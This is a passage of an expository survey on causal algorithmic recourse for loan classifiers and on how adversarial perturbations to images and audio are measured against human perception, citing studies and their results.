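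Predicting how an intervention would affect one person takes three steps. Suppose an applicant earns $75,000 and has savings of $25,000, modeled as 0.3 times her salary plus a background term, U₂, and she gets a raise to $85,000. The first step is to calculate her background term, U₂ = 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500. The second is to replace the salary equation with the new value, 85,000. The third is to recalculate everything that depends on salary, using the same background term, so her savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500, or $28,000.

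### Minimising the cost of actions

The search problem in the first section minimised the distance between two records. Karimi and colleagues minimise the cost of an action instead:

minimise cost(a) over all permitted actions a, subject to f(x(a)) ≠ f(x)

Here x(a) is the record that the three steps produce, and it must still be believable.

In their example, the bank grants a loan when salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings, which gives $200,000 and leaves her $25,000 short. If only one feature changed, she would need a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But she saves 30% of any extra salary, so each extra dollar of salary adds $1 directly and 5 × $0.30 = $1.50 through her savings. A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough.

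The resulting record, with a salary of $85,000 and savings of $28,000, is farther from the original than one in which only savings rise to $30,000. But the extra savings follow from the raise without any separate action, so the measure of effort includes only the raise. With each change divided by its column's range, the raise takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to savings. However, the equations leave out time. If the applicant reapplied on the day of her raise, her savings would not yet have grown, so her total under the bank's formula would be only $210,000 and the bank would refuse her again.

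Karimi and colleagues also tried the method on German credit records. One applicant, a 32-year-old man, wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months. The usual counterfactual search recommended waiting until he was 38. The causal search recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the loan to 22 months. By the study's measure, this took 42% less effort. For 50 refused applicants, the usual advice required on average 39% more effort than the causal advice under one model and 65% more under another. These figures depend on a causal graph the researchers assumed and on linear equations they fitted to the records.

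### When a counterfactual works as advice

Karimi and colleagues prove that a person who makes the changes in a counterfactual is, in general, guaranteed to end up at that counterfactual only if none of the changed features has downstream effects. If background terms simply add to the rest of each equation, a feature i that the person does not act on ends up at

xᵢ(a) = xᵢ + gᵢ(new values of its causes) − gᵢ(old values of its causes)

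where gᵢ is the part of its equation that depends on its causes. If nothing the person acts on has downstream effects, those causes keep their old values, the two g terms cancel and the feature stays the same. Otherwise, at least one other feature will usually move. The person then ends up with a different record, for which the model may return a different decision.

In the loan example, savings affect nothing else, so raising them to $30,000 produces exactly the change the counterfactual describes. Raising the salary to $100,000 also increases savings, to $32,500. The applicant gets the loan, but she has earned $15,000 more than she needed to. An action whose result differs from the counterfactual can therefore just waste effort, though in the rice example it may fail to achieve its goal.

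To reach the counterfactual with a salary of $100,000 and savings still at $25,000, she would have to spend the $7,500 she would normally save. A distance function counts only the features that change, so it ignores any effort needed to keep a feature the same.

### What a person can change

Rules for tables often label each column as changeable or fixed. A causal model also allows for features that a person can influence but not set directly, such as a credit score, which may rise when they earn or save more. Karimi and colleagues let such features change only as a result of other actions. If a feature must never change, the search may not act on any of its causes either. In their example, keeping race fixed means keeping birthplace fixed too.

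Actions also differ in whether they replace a feature's usual causes or add to them. An applicant who borrows $5,000 from her family can go on saving 30% of her salary, so the loan adds to the savings equation instead of replacing it. A climate-controlled greenhouse, however, cancels the effect of altitude on temperature.

One action can also change several features at once, as when a new job raises an applicant's salary and resets their length of employment. In the thermometer example, a causal model can include the room's temperature as a common cause of both readings, so heating the room counts as a single action.

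### Explaining a decision without a causal model

Banks rarely know the equations that link their customers' salaries, savings and debts. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* avoids needing them by defining a counterfactual as a statement about the score the model would have returned if some features had been different and the rest had stayed the same. Anyone with access to the model can check such a statement by running the model on the changed features. The paper gives three purposes for explanations: to understand a decision, to contest it, and to learn what could change the result in future.

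Karimi and colleagues agree that counterfactuals are useful for auditing models and finding errors in people's data. They object to the third purpose, advising people on what to change, because advice given without a causal model still assumes that features don't affect one another or that people can hold them fixed without effort. This objection is convincing, but it doesn't affect the first two purposes. If changing only an applicant's race changes the decision, the applicant has grounds to contest it, whatever effects race has in the world.

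### Advice when the causal model is uncertain

Collecting more data doesn't always remove the uncertainty. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen et al., 2020) presents two causal models that produce the same records and the same results in every experiment. Each model draws a hidden number from 0 to K, with every number equally likely. In some circumstances, one model sets a feature to that number and the other sets it to K minus that number. Across a population, the feature has the same distribution in both models. But for a person whose hidden number is 0, the same action can set the feature to 0 in one model and K in the other. So unless an action has no downstream effects, data alone can't generally guarantee that it will work for a particular person.

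The paper offers two methods for cases where the causal graph is known but the equations are not. The first averages over many possible equations, assuming that the background terms are additive and normally distributed. It recommends an action only if

average score − γ × standard deviation of the score ≥ 0.5

where 0.5 is the score needed for approval and a larger γ makes the advice more cautious. The second method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on people who match the applicant in every feature that the action can't influence.

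The researchers tested both methods on simulated loan applicants with seven features. Because they had written the simulation, they could check whether each recommendation would have worked. The table gives the share that worked, followed by the average size of the recommended change as a percentage of the features' ranges.

| Causal equations used | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
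|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100%, cost 15.8 | 100%, cost 11.0 | 100%, cost 15.2 |
| One set of fitted linear equations | 19%, cost 15.4 | 80%, cost 11.0 | 94%, cost 15.6 |
| One set of fitted curves | 41%, cost 15.6 | 87%, cost 11.1 | 92%, cost 15.1 |
| Average over many equations | 100%, cost 18.0 | 100%, cost 11.7 | 100%, cost 16.3 |
| Average effect on similar people | 94%, cost 23.7 | 95%, cost 12.0 | 100%, cost 17.9 |

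With a single set of fitted equations, the search selects the smallest action predicted to reach the boundary, so a small error in the equations can leave the applicant on the wrong side. The cautious methods are designed to move the applicant further past the boundary. Under logistic regression, their recommended actions were 14% to 50% larger than those based on the true equations.

Both methods still need the causal graph, and records often fit several graphs equally well. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) describes a mortgage applicant whose savings may reduce debt or whose debt may prevent saving. The smallest change that works under each assumption fails under the other. Setting both savings and debt is a slightly larger change but works in both cases, because it no longer matters which affects the other.

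Li and colleagues compare a strict method, which requires an action to succeed under every graph that fits, with a looser one, which requires success under a chosen share of them. In simulations with 20 features and 20 possible graphs, the strict method found advice for 341 of 1,000 people, and it worked for 251 of them. Requiring success under only 80% of the graphs produced advice for 436 people, but it worked for only 184, because an action could fail under up to four graphs and the true graph could be among them. All 436 recommendations, including those that failed, had passed a final check against the fitted models.

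Relaxing the requirement helped more in a simulated loan problem where applicants could not directly change their savings. With eight possible graphs, the strict method found advice for 19 of 1,000 people. Requiring success under half the graphs raised this to 202, and more people ended up with advice that worked. Both methods assume that the true graph is one of those considered and that no hidden factor affects several features at once.

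### Improving the outcome as well as the score

Even a perfect causal model of the features can lead to advice that changes the classifier's prediction without changing the condition it predicts. For example, warming one of the two thermometers by hand may change the prediction, but the room stays cold. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give the example of a hospital that uses symptoms to predict whether visitors have Covid. Cough drops may change the prediction for an infected visitor without curing the infection.

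They therefore add the real outcome to the causal model and look for the cheapest action that satisfies

P(good outcome | current record, action) ≥ γ

Here γ is the required chance of a good outcome. The search changes only causes of the outcome, such as vaccination, never its symptoms. In three of the four simulated settings, people could change the score with little effort without improving the outcome. In these settings, ordinary counterfactuals and causal advice aimed at the score led to improvement rates close to zero, while the new method reliably led to improvement, though its recommendations took more effort to follow. In a hiring example, the score-based methods recommended adding activity to a GitHub profile, while the new method recommended a degree or work experience.

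Someone who really improves also needs the model to notice. Suppose the model's average score after the action equals γ, and it accepts scores above t. If η is the chance of acceptance, accepted scores are at most 1 and refused scores at most t, so γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t. Rearranging gives

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the chance of acceptance is at least 90%. This bound holds only if the model's scores remain accurate after people have acted.

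Models may lose that accuracy when many people follow the same advice. If thousands of job applicants inflate their GitHub activity, a retrained model will learn to ignore it, and applicants who followed the advice may be refused again. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with a causal model fitted to college grades. After retraining, acceptance among people who followed score-based advice fell by nearly 80%, while advice aimed at real improvement worked as well as before. The simulation deliberately made it easier to act on the effects of the outcome than on its causes, so the drop shows what can happen when gaming is attractive.

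Even when people change a real cause of being qualified, a retrained model may still refuse them. In another of their examples, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, and the model accepts anyone with a degree and GitHub activity. It refuses only people with neither, who tend to be less self-reliant. If they all get degrees, only 18% of them become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, a retrained model refuses everyone with a degree and GitHub activity, including people the original model would have accepted.

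A lender can also change the model to make gaming less rewarding. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study a linear model with weights w, where people respond with the action

a = (κ/2) C⁻¹Gw

The matrix G contains the effects of each action on all the features, C contains the costs, and κ measures how strongly people respond. The formula doesn't include the action's effect on whether someone will repay. People therefore do whatever raises their score at the lowest cost, even if that means opening dummy credit card accounts, unless the lender chooses w with their response in mind. Avasarala and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if κ is small enough. In tests on credit data, accounting for causal effects reduced the incentive to game the model, though the lender still has to know the causal graph. Giving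 less weight to features that people can manipulate may also make predictions less accurate, because some of these features, such as symptoms of an infection, are good evidence as long as nobody hides them.

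## Images: what people see and what pixel distances measure

A causal model needs features that mean something on their own, such as salary or savings. A single pixel in a photograph does not, so nobody can write an equation for its causes or look up how hard it is to change. Research on image attacks has instead mostly used norms to measure the size of a change, assuming that a small change leaves a picture looking the same and a large one does not. However, people can notice a change with a small norm and miss one with a large norm.

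### A shifted stroke and a rewritten digit

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* that shifting an image by one pixel produces a large L2 distance, although the image looks the same to people. In a 28-by-28 picture of a handwritten digit, with brightness from 0 to 1, moving an upright, sharp-edged stroke 20 pixels tall one pixel sideways clears 20 pixels and fills 20 others. Few people would notice the change, but the L2 distance is √40, or about 6.3.

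In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a picture of a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. The L2 distance between the two pictures is at most √20, or about 4.5, even if every changed pixel went from black to white. Any L2 limit large enough to allow the harmless shift therefore also allows this change of digit.

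The same thing happens with photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19. When they added random noise with the same L2 norm to the original photograph, the noise was hard to see. Norms can't distinguish the two changes because they don't depend on how the changed pixels are arranged. Moving the pineapple's pixel changes to random positions in the photograph would leave all four norms the same.

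### Too sensitive or too invariant

Tramèr and colleagues distinguish the familiar sensitivity-based adversarial examples from invariance-based ones, both within a given norm limit. In an invariance-based example, the perturbation changes the correct label but not the model's prediction, as when a model still classifies the rewritten 3 as a 3.

Defending against one kind can create the other. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that turns a certain picture of a 3 into another digit. Because the norm doesn't match human vision, some other picture is farther than ε* from the original and still clearly a 3. Suppose a defender trains the model to keep its answer for every change up to size ε. If ε is no larger than ε*, the model may still get the distant 3 wrong, but if ε is larger, the model must keep answering "3" for a picture that has become a different digit.

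A better distance function would ease this conflict, but a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance "aligned" if every picture is closer to all pictures with the same label than to any with a different label. With such a distance and one labelled example of each digit, anyone could classify every new picture correctly by finding the nearest example.

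To measure the problem, the researchers wrote a program that finds the training image most similar to a given digit but showing a different digit, after trying small rotations and shifts. The program then makes the original more like that image, within the limit. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people labelled altered and untouched digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

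| Who made the change | Limit | Altered digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Program | L0 (typically about 25 pixels) | 55% |
| Program | L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% |
| Researcher | L-infinity, 0.3 | 26% |
| Program | L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% |
| Researcher | L-infinity, 0.4 | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then ran several models on the program's successful alterations. On the L0 set, an undefended network matched people's new labels in 80% of cases, while five models built to resist adversarial examples matched them in 27% to 58%. On the set with an L-infinity limit of 0.4, the undefended network matched them in 51% of cases and the defended models in 8% to 27%. Some of the defences were designed for smaller changes or a different norm, so not all of these figures show a defence failing at what it was designed to do. But the model that scored 8% had kept 60% accuracy under conventional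 attacks with the same limit.

A mathematical guarantee doesn't solve the problem, because it can guarantee that a model's answer will stay the same even when it should change. One model came with a correct proof that, for at least 87% of the test digits, no L-infinity change of up to 0.4 could alter its correct answer. On 100 digits altered by the program, the model's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

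Such a model can still score well on ordinary tests because the test digits are all centred and straightened, which makes some crude features informative. The number of bright pixels, for instance, helps identify an 8 in this collection, even after large changes in brightness, but is little help with digits drawn elsewhere. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the models agree with people more often, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

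These experiments used very large limits, such as an L-infinity limit of 0.4, which lets every pixel change by 40% of the brightness range. Attacks on photographs commonly use 8/255, or about 3%. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues rely on examples from other studies, such as a pattern of size 16/255 that makes a cat look like a printed shower curtain. They also cite evidence that changes of 32/255, a limit some defences have aimed for, can blend one class of small colour photograph into another. These examples are strong evidence against raising the limits without checking what the altered images show, but only weak evidence that models trained at 8/255 are already too invariant.

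### Structure, colour and position

Several distance functions try to capture what a norm leaves out. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, dates from 2004 and compares small patches at the same position in two images. For patches x and y, it is

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² is its variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance between the patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for a whole image is the average over its patches, and identical images score 1.

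Brightening every pixel of a smooth patch of sky by 0.03 gives an SSIM of 0.998 if the patch has an average brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.03, using the common constants of 0.0001 and 0.0009. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 has the same typical L2 size but lowers the SSIM to 0.75, because the noise is unrelated to the patch's pattern. On a patch of grass with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same noise gives 0.99. This fits the common experience that grain is easier to see in a clear sky than in grass. However, SSIM compares patches at fixed positions, so a small shift can lower it a lot.

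Colour needs its own measure, because equal steps in a pixel's red, green and blue values are not equally visible. The CIELAB colour system describes a colour by its lightness L, its position a between green and red, and its position b between blue and yellow. The simplest colour distance is then

ΔE = √[(ΔL)² + (Δa)² + (Δb)²]

The system's designers chose the scales so that equal distances would correspond to roughly equal visible differences. But a colour distance doesn't take account of the object. A wall can plausibly be many colours and a face only a few, so a change that is unremarkable on a wall may look unnatural on a face at the same ΔE.

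Xiao and colleagues leave colours alone and move the pixels. Their attack gives each pixel p a sideways displacement uₚ and a vertical displacement vₚ, then fills in the new image by blending the four nearest original pixels. To keep the warping smooth, it penalises neighbouring pixels that move differently:

Σ √[(uₚ − u_q)² + (vₚ − v_q)²], summed over all neighbouring pairs p and q

The attack minimises this penalty, with a small weight, together with a term that pushes the model towards a chosen wrong class. It fooled two networks on more than 98% of small colour photographs. The penalty is zero when a whole picture shifts by one pixel, whereas L2 overstates such a small change. It is also zero for a ten-pixel shift, because it measures how much the picture is distorted and ignores how far it has moved.

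### Comparing a network's responses

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS, compares images by the responses they cause inside a neural network trained to recognise objects. Early layers of such a network respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to textures and parts of objects. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use this version:

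1. Run both images through the network. Each layer l produces a grid of width wₗ and height hₗ, with a list of responses at every position.
2. Scale each list to a length of 1, so that only the pattern of responses matters.
3. Divide the results for each layer by √(wₗhₗ), so that layers with large grids don't dominate.
4. Join all the numbers into one long list, φ(x).

The distance is the straight-line length between the two lists:

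d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

The original LPIPS also weights the responses to fit people's judgements of similarity. Laidlaw and colleagues omit these weights because the distance matches those judgements well without them.

They use LPIPS to define a new threat model. Ideally, an attacker could make any change that people can't see, meaning any x' for which d*(x, x') ≤ ε*, where d* is how different two images look to people and ε* is the point at which they begin to notice. Nobody can calculate d*, so Laidlaw and colleagues substitute LPIPS and allow any x' with d(x, x') ≤ ε. Their strongest attack maximises

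miss-classification score − λ·max(0, d(x, x') − ε)

The score is the model's highest raw score for a wrong class minus its raw score for the correct one. The second term penalises changes beyond the limit.

To test LPIPS as a substitute for human judgment, the researchers showed people an original photograph and an attacked version for one second each, separated by a quarter-second blank screen, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three strengths. Participants called only 4.1% of identical pairs different, so they were seldom guessing. The share of "different" answers for an attack had a correlation of 0.94 with its average LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. Even LPIPS from an untrained network matched people's answers better than L2 did.

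The figure of 0.94 is based on averages for whole attacks, so it supports using LPIPS to set limits that make different attacks about equally noticeable, but not to predict whether people will notice the change to a particular photograph.

Training against the broader threat model also protected against more kinds of attack. On photographs from 100 classes, a model trained against L-infinity attacks classified 55.7% of images correctly under such attacks but only 4.6% of warped ones. A model trained against LPIPS-limited attacks scored 45.0% and 51.3% on the same tests. It also classified 32.5% of the images correctly under every one of five pixel, compression, warping and recolouring attacks, none of which were used in its training. The best alternative reached 12.3%. This training lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs to 72.6%, from 89.1% for a normally trained model, and the strongest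 LPIPS-limited attack still reduced the model's accuracy to 2.4%.

### Attacking the measuring instrument

LPIPS is calculated by a neural network, so an attacker can target it like any other network. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used 12,227 sets of three images, each with a reference and two distorted copies. In every set, everyone asked had chosen the same copy as more similar to the reference. Ghildyal and Liu made a small change to that copy and checked whether the metric now ranked the other copy as closer.

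The table shows results for L2, SSIM, LPIPS based on AlexNet, and DISTS, a learned metric that tolerates small differences in texture and position. The last two columns include only sets on which the metric agreed with people before the attack.

| Metric | Agreement with people before the attack | Rankings reversed by PGD | Rankings reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
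| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS matched human judgments most often and was also the easiest of the four to fool. DISTS was almost as accurate and much harder to fool with PGD, so an accurate metric doesn't have to be this vulnerable, but changing a single pixel still reversed two thirds of its rankings. The images were only 64 pixels wide, so one pixel matters more than it would in a full-size photograph. Ghildyal and Liu judged the changes imperceptible themselves and did not test this on participants.

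An attacker can sometimes fool a metric without access to it. Ghildyal and Liu took 2,726 images warped to fool LPIPS and tested other metrics on them. The warped images reversed 2% to 31% of the rankings that those metrics had previously got right, and adding 20 steps of PGD raised the range to 10% to 43%.

All these attacks make a similar image appear distant. An LPIPS limit can therefore exclude changes that people would not notice, and a model trained to resist attacks within the limit may be unprepared for them. Ghildyal and Liu did not test for the opposite failure, an obvious change with a small LPIPS distance, which would matter more to someone who uses the limit as proof that an attack is invisible. The study by Laidlaw and colleagues offers some reassurance, because two of its seven attacks searched for harmful changes within an LPIPS limit, and the link between LPIPS distance and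 people's answers held across all seven.

### Asking people whether an image looks altered

Some attacks set no limit on pixel changes and recolour or redraw parts of an image in ways meant to look natural. Their designers often describe the results as imperceptible. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim for six such attacks, using 34,600 ratings from 346 participants.

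Each participant rated 50 untouched photographs and 50 altered ones, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Participants first had to pass tests of colour vision and understanding, and Fazlija and colleagues excluded anyone who failed two or more of six attention checks. They used an equivalence test because failing to find a difference with an ordinary significance test is not evidence that there is none. An attack passes the equivalence test only if the ratings show that the averages for real and altered images lie within 0.2 of each other.

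None of the six attacks passed. The table lists each attack's success against the classifier, its average ratings, and two automatic scores. TOPIQ compares each altered image with its original, and higher is better. The Fréchet distance compares the overall statistics of the altered and real image sets, and lower is better. The first three attacks change colours, and the others use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

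| Attack | Success | Rating of altered images | Rating of real images | TOPIQ | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 0.458 | 1,329 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 0.299 | 548 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 0.346 | 147 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 0.391 | 696 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 0.359 | 1,865 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 0.278 | 793 |

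AdvPP had the smallest gap between real and altered images, at 1.11 points, which is still more than five times the permitted margin. It was also the least successful attack, while Natural Color Fool, which fooled the classifier most often, had the widest gap. SemanticAdv only shifts an image's hue and saturation, yet its gap was smaller than those of the two more elaborate colour attacks. AdvPP and ACA also made people doubt the real photographs they saw alongside the altered ones.

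The attacks probably looked worse because Fazlija and colleagues used a classifier trained to resist L-infinity changes of up to 4/255, so they may have needed more drastic alterations than they would against an ordinary network. The examples printed in the original papers show similar but milder flaws. Participants also knew to look for alterations, unlike someone scrolling past the images. The study therefore refutes a general claim that these attacks are imperceptible, but it doesn't establish how visible they are against every model.

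Fazlija and colleagues conclude that automatic quality scores ranked the attacks almost in the opposite order to people. The Fréchet distance supports this only weakly, because it tends to be higher when there are fewer images, and the researchers calculated it only from successful attacks, about 2,700 images for Natural Color Fool and 240 for AdvPP. TOPIQ avoids this problem because it scores each image separately. Its correlation with people's ratings of individual images rarely exceeded 0.3 and was close to zero for three of the attacks, which is better evidence that automatic scores can't replace participants.

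A full study of one attack costs about £215. The researchers also tried GPT-4o, a multimodal model from 2024, which could rate the full set of 2,966 images for about $4.90. It gave negative ratings to at least 87% of the altered images from four attacks, but to only 61% from ACA and 29% from AdvPP. Such a model may help identify obvious attacks, but its approval is weak evidence that an attack is hard to notice, since it missed most of the images from the subtlest one.

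Laidlaw et al. and Fazlija et al. also asked different questions. Showing people two images in quick succession tests whether they can see any difference, even if both images look natural, while showing them one image alone tests whether it looks altered. Changing a shirt from blue to green would fail the first test but could pass the second, so anyone claiming imperceptibility needs to specify which test they mean.

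### Reporting a change without calling it invisible

Some recent papers report measured distances without making claims about what people can see. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, by Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), describes an attack that alters a photograph within an L-infinity limit of 8/255 to change how confident a model appears without changing its answer. For scale, the researchers compare the attack with the everyday operations of re-saving the image as a high-quality JPEG and cropping two pixels before resizing.

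*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports LPIPS and SSIM for a collection of 216,000 attacked images used to test detectors of AI-generated pictures. A lower LPIPS and a higher SSIM mean that an image is closer to the original.

| Change | Average LPIPS | Average SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |
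| Eddoubi and colleagues, 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues, 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues, 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The attack's LPIPS distance from the original is about the same as the small crop's and eleven times the JPEG compression's. Its SSIM with the original is much higher than the crop's, because even a slight crop moves details to new positions. Comparing the attack and the crop by SSIM alone could therefore make the attack look very mild.

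Khanmohammadi and colleagues say that their changes are visible on close inspection in a minority of images, and LPIPS reached 0.385 in the worst case. Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call any of their changes imperceptible, because a low LPIPS shows only low measured distortion. Reporting LPIPS with that caveat is better than quoting the L-infinity limit alone, but a crop and a layer of noise with the same LPIPS may not be equally noticeable, so claims about visibility still need to be tested with human participants.

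### Filtering out adversarial noise

A counterfactual explanation for an image classifier has to show a change that people can see. If the classifier labels a person in a photograph "blond", the explanation should show what would change the label to "not blond", such as darker hair. Searching only for the smallest change that switches the label usually produces faint noise instead.

Many current methods avoid this with a diffusion model, which has learned to turn noisy images into clean ones that resemble its training data. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, describe a method called ACE, which works roughly as follows:

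1. It adds random noise to the current image, which drowns out faint adversarial patterns.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise in several steps and restores only the kinds of detail it has learned to expect.
3. The classifier scores the cleaned image. The program then calculates backwards, through the classifier and all the cleaning steps, how each pixel of the input affected the score.
4. The program moves the image slightly in the direction that favours the desired class, with a penalty for moving far from the original, and returns to the first step.
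5. At the end, it restores the original pixels in regions that don't need to change and uses the diffusion model to blend the edges.

Most of the filtering happens in the third step, during the backward calculation. Adding a pattern that the diffusion model would erase to the input barely changes the cleaned image, so the calculation gives that pattern almost no weight.

The two-thermometer example shows this. Suppose the cleaning step replaces both readings with their average, m. The fragile model accepts an input when 8x₁ − 6x₂ is at least 12, and after cleaning this expression becomes 8m − 6m = 2m, or x₁ + x₂. Without cleaning, the search raises the first reading and lowers the second, but with cleaning it raises both equally, from (5, 5) to (6, 6).

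A real diffusion model is a less reliable filter. With too little noise, an adversarial pattern can survive the cleaning, and with too much, the model redraws details that have nothing to do with the decision. Each move also requires running all the cleaning steps and backpropagating through them. Some related methods, including DiME, add noise to the photograph only once, then steer the noisy version towards the desired class as the diffusion model cleans it.

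### Searching through an invertible model

An older family of methods, which includes Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals, searches through the codes of an invertible network, also called a normalizing flow. The network converts every image into a code and back without loss, which avoids accidental changes from imperfect reconstruction. It can also represent adversarial images, but the search stays near real data because a step of a given size in the code moves the image much farther in directions in which real images vary than in other directions.

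For the thermometers, a simple code could have two numbers, z₁ and z₂, with x₁ = z₁ + 0.1z₂ and x₂ = z₁ − 0.1z₂. A step in z₁ moves both readings together, and a step of the same size in z₂ moves each reading a tenth as far, in opposite directions. For the fragile model, the steepest direction in the code is 2 units of z₁ for every 1.4 of z₂, which raises the first reading by 2.14 and the second by 1.86. The search stops at about (5.72, 5.62), the same point as with the Mahalanobis distance. Both approaches count a small move away from the data as a large distance, whereas the averaging filter makes such a move impossible.

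### Why a realistic picture can still explain nothing

Bender and colleagues argue that research on visual counterfactuals has concentrated too much on image quality and small changes. As with tabular data, a plausible counterfactual may not faithfully reflect how the classifier decides. If a classifier identifies an object by its background, a counterfactual that changes the background is more useful than one that changes the object, even if the image looks worse.

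They also argue that a search can stay on the data manifold and still find an adversarial example. A classifier's score may have small, accidental bumps and dips even among realistic images, and a search for the nearest change of class will tend to exploit them. Suppose a photographed face is close to the boundary between "smiling" and "serious". The smallest realistic change might be a faint mixture of adjustments to the skin, hair and lighting. A definite change to the mouth would be larger but much easier to understand.

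Their own method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), adds three things to diffusion filtering. It trains a second network to approximate the classifier while smoothing out abrupt local changes in the score, and uses that network to guide the search. It restores original pixels wherever a change wasn't needed, and does this after every move instead of only at the end, so the whole search stays among images with few changes. Like Russell's method for tables, it also looks for further explanations that don't reuse earlier changes. If a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background, and the first explanation removes the bow tie, the next one must keep the bow tie and might remove the hat.

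Each search ends only when the original classifier's decision has changed, so a finished counterfactual works on the original model as well as on its imitation. Bender and colleagues report that using SCE to reduce a model's reliance on misleading features also improved its accuracy.

Smoothing is harder to justify for some uses. SCE is designed to show the main features behind a decision, so it makes sense to ignore bumps and dips that don't fit the classifier's general behaviour. But they are still part of the classifier, and an attacker can exploit them. A developer who wants to know how easily the decision could flip also needs the unsmoothed search, even if the result looks like faint noise.

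## Audio: limits based on human hearing

Attacks on sound recordings also tend to add faint noise. A digital recording is a list of air pressure measurements, often 16,000 per second. The norms used for pixels apply to this list unchanged, but they are worse at predicting what people notice. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* that minimising a norm tends to leave an image looking the same, but people can often hear the noise added to a recording.

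Whether people hear a noise depends on what other sounds are playing at the same time. An L-infinity limit sets the same maximum amplitude throughout a recording, so noise that may be covered by speech can be just as strong in the pause between two words, where there is no speech to cover it. A loud sound also hides a quiet one much better if the two have a similar pitch.

### Decibels and the signal-to-noise ratio

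Audio researchers usually measure a perturbation in decibels (dB), a logarithmic unit for comparing two energies. A difference of 10 dB is a factor of 10, and 20 dB is a factor of 100. The signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, compares the recording with the perturbation:

SNR = 10·log₁₀(P(x) / P(δ))

P is the average of the squared values, and a higher SNR means a weaker perturbation. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) requires an SNR of at least 27 dB. Since 10^2.7 is about 501, the speech must have at least about 500 times as much energy as the perturbation. The paper enforces this by limiting the change in each value to √(P(x)/501), or about 4.5% of the recording's typical (root-mean-square) level.

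However, the SNR is calculated from the average power over the whole recording. Suppose half of a recording is speech with a power of 1,000 and the other half is near-silence with a power of 0.1. The average power is about 500, so a steady noise with a power of 1 gives an SNR of 27 dB. The ratio is 30 dB during the speech but −10 dB during the near-silence, where the noise has ten times the power of the original sound.

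SNR can also overstate a change. Reversing the sign of every sample in a recording x normally makes no audible difference, but the perturbation is −2x, which has four times the energy of the recording and gives an SNR of −6 dB. *E2E-VGuard* (2025) cites earlier research in which L2 matched human hearing better than the other norms. SNR is the L2 norm of the perturbation relative to that of the recording, so L2 has both faults too.

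### The masking threshold

Frequency masking is the effect by which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. MP3 compression uses it to save space, by discarding what people are unlikely to hear. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the MP3 thresholds to decide where a perturbation may go. Qin and colleagues calculate a similar threshold as follows:

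1. They split the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 values, or 0.128 seconds.
2. For each window, they calculate the energy at each frequency and convert it to decibels, on a scale that puts the loudest component at 96 dB.
3. They look for maskers, which are peaks that are loud enough to hear in silence and louder than anything else close to them in pitch.
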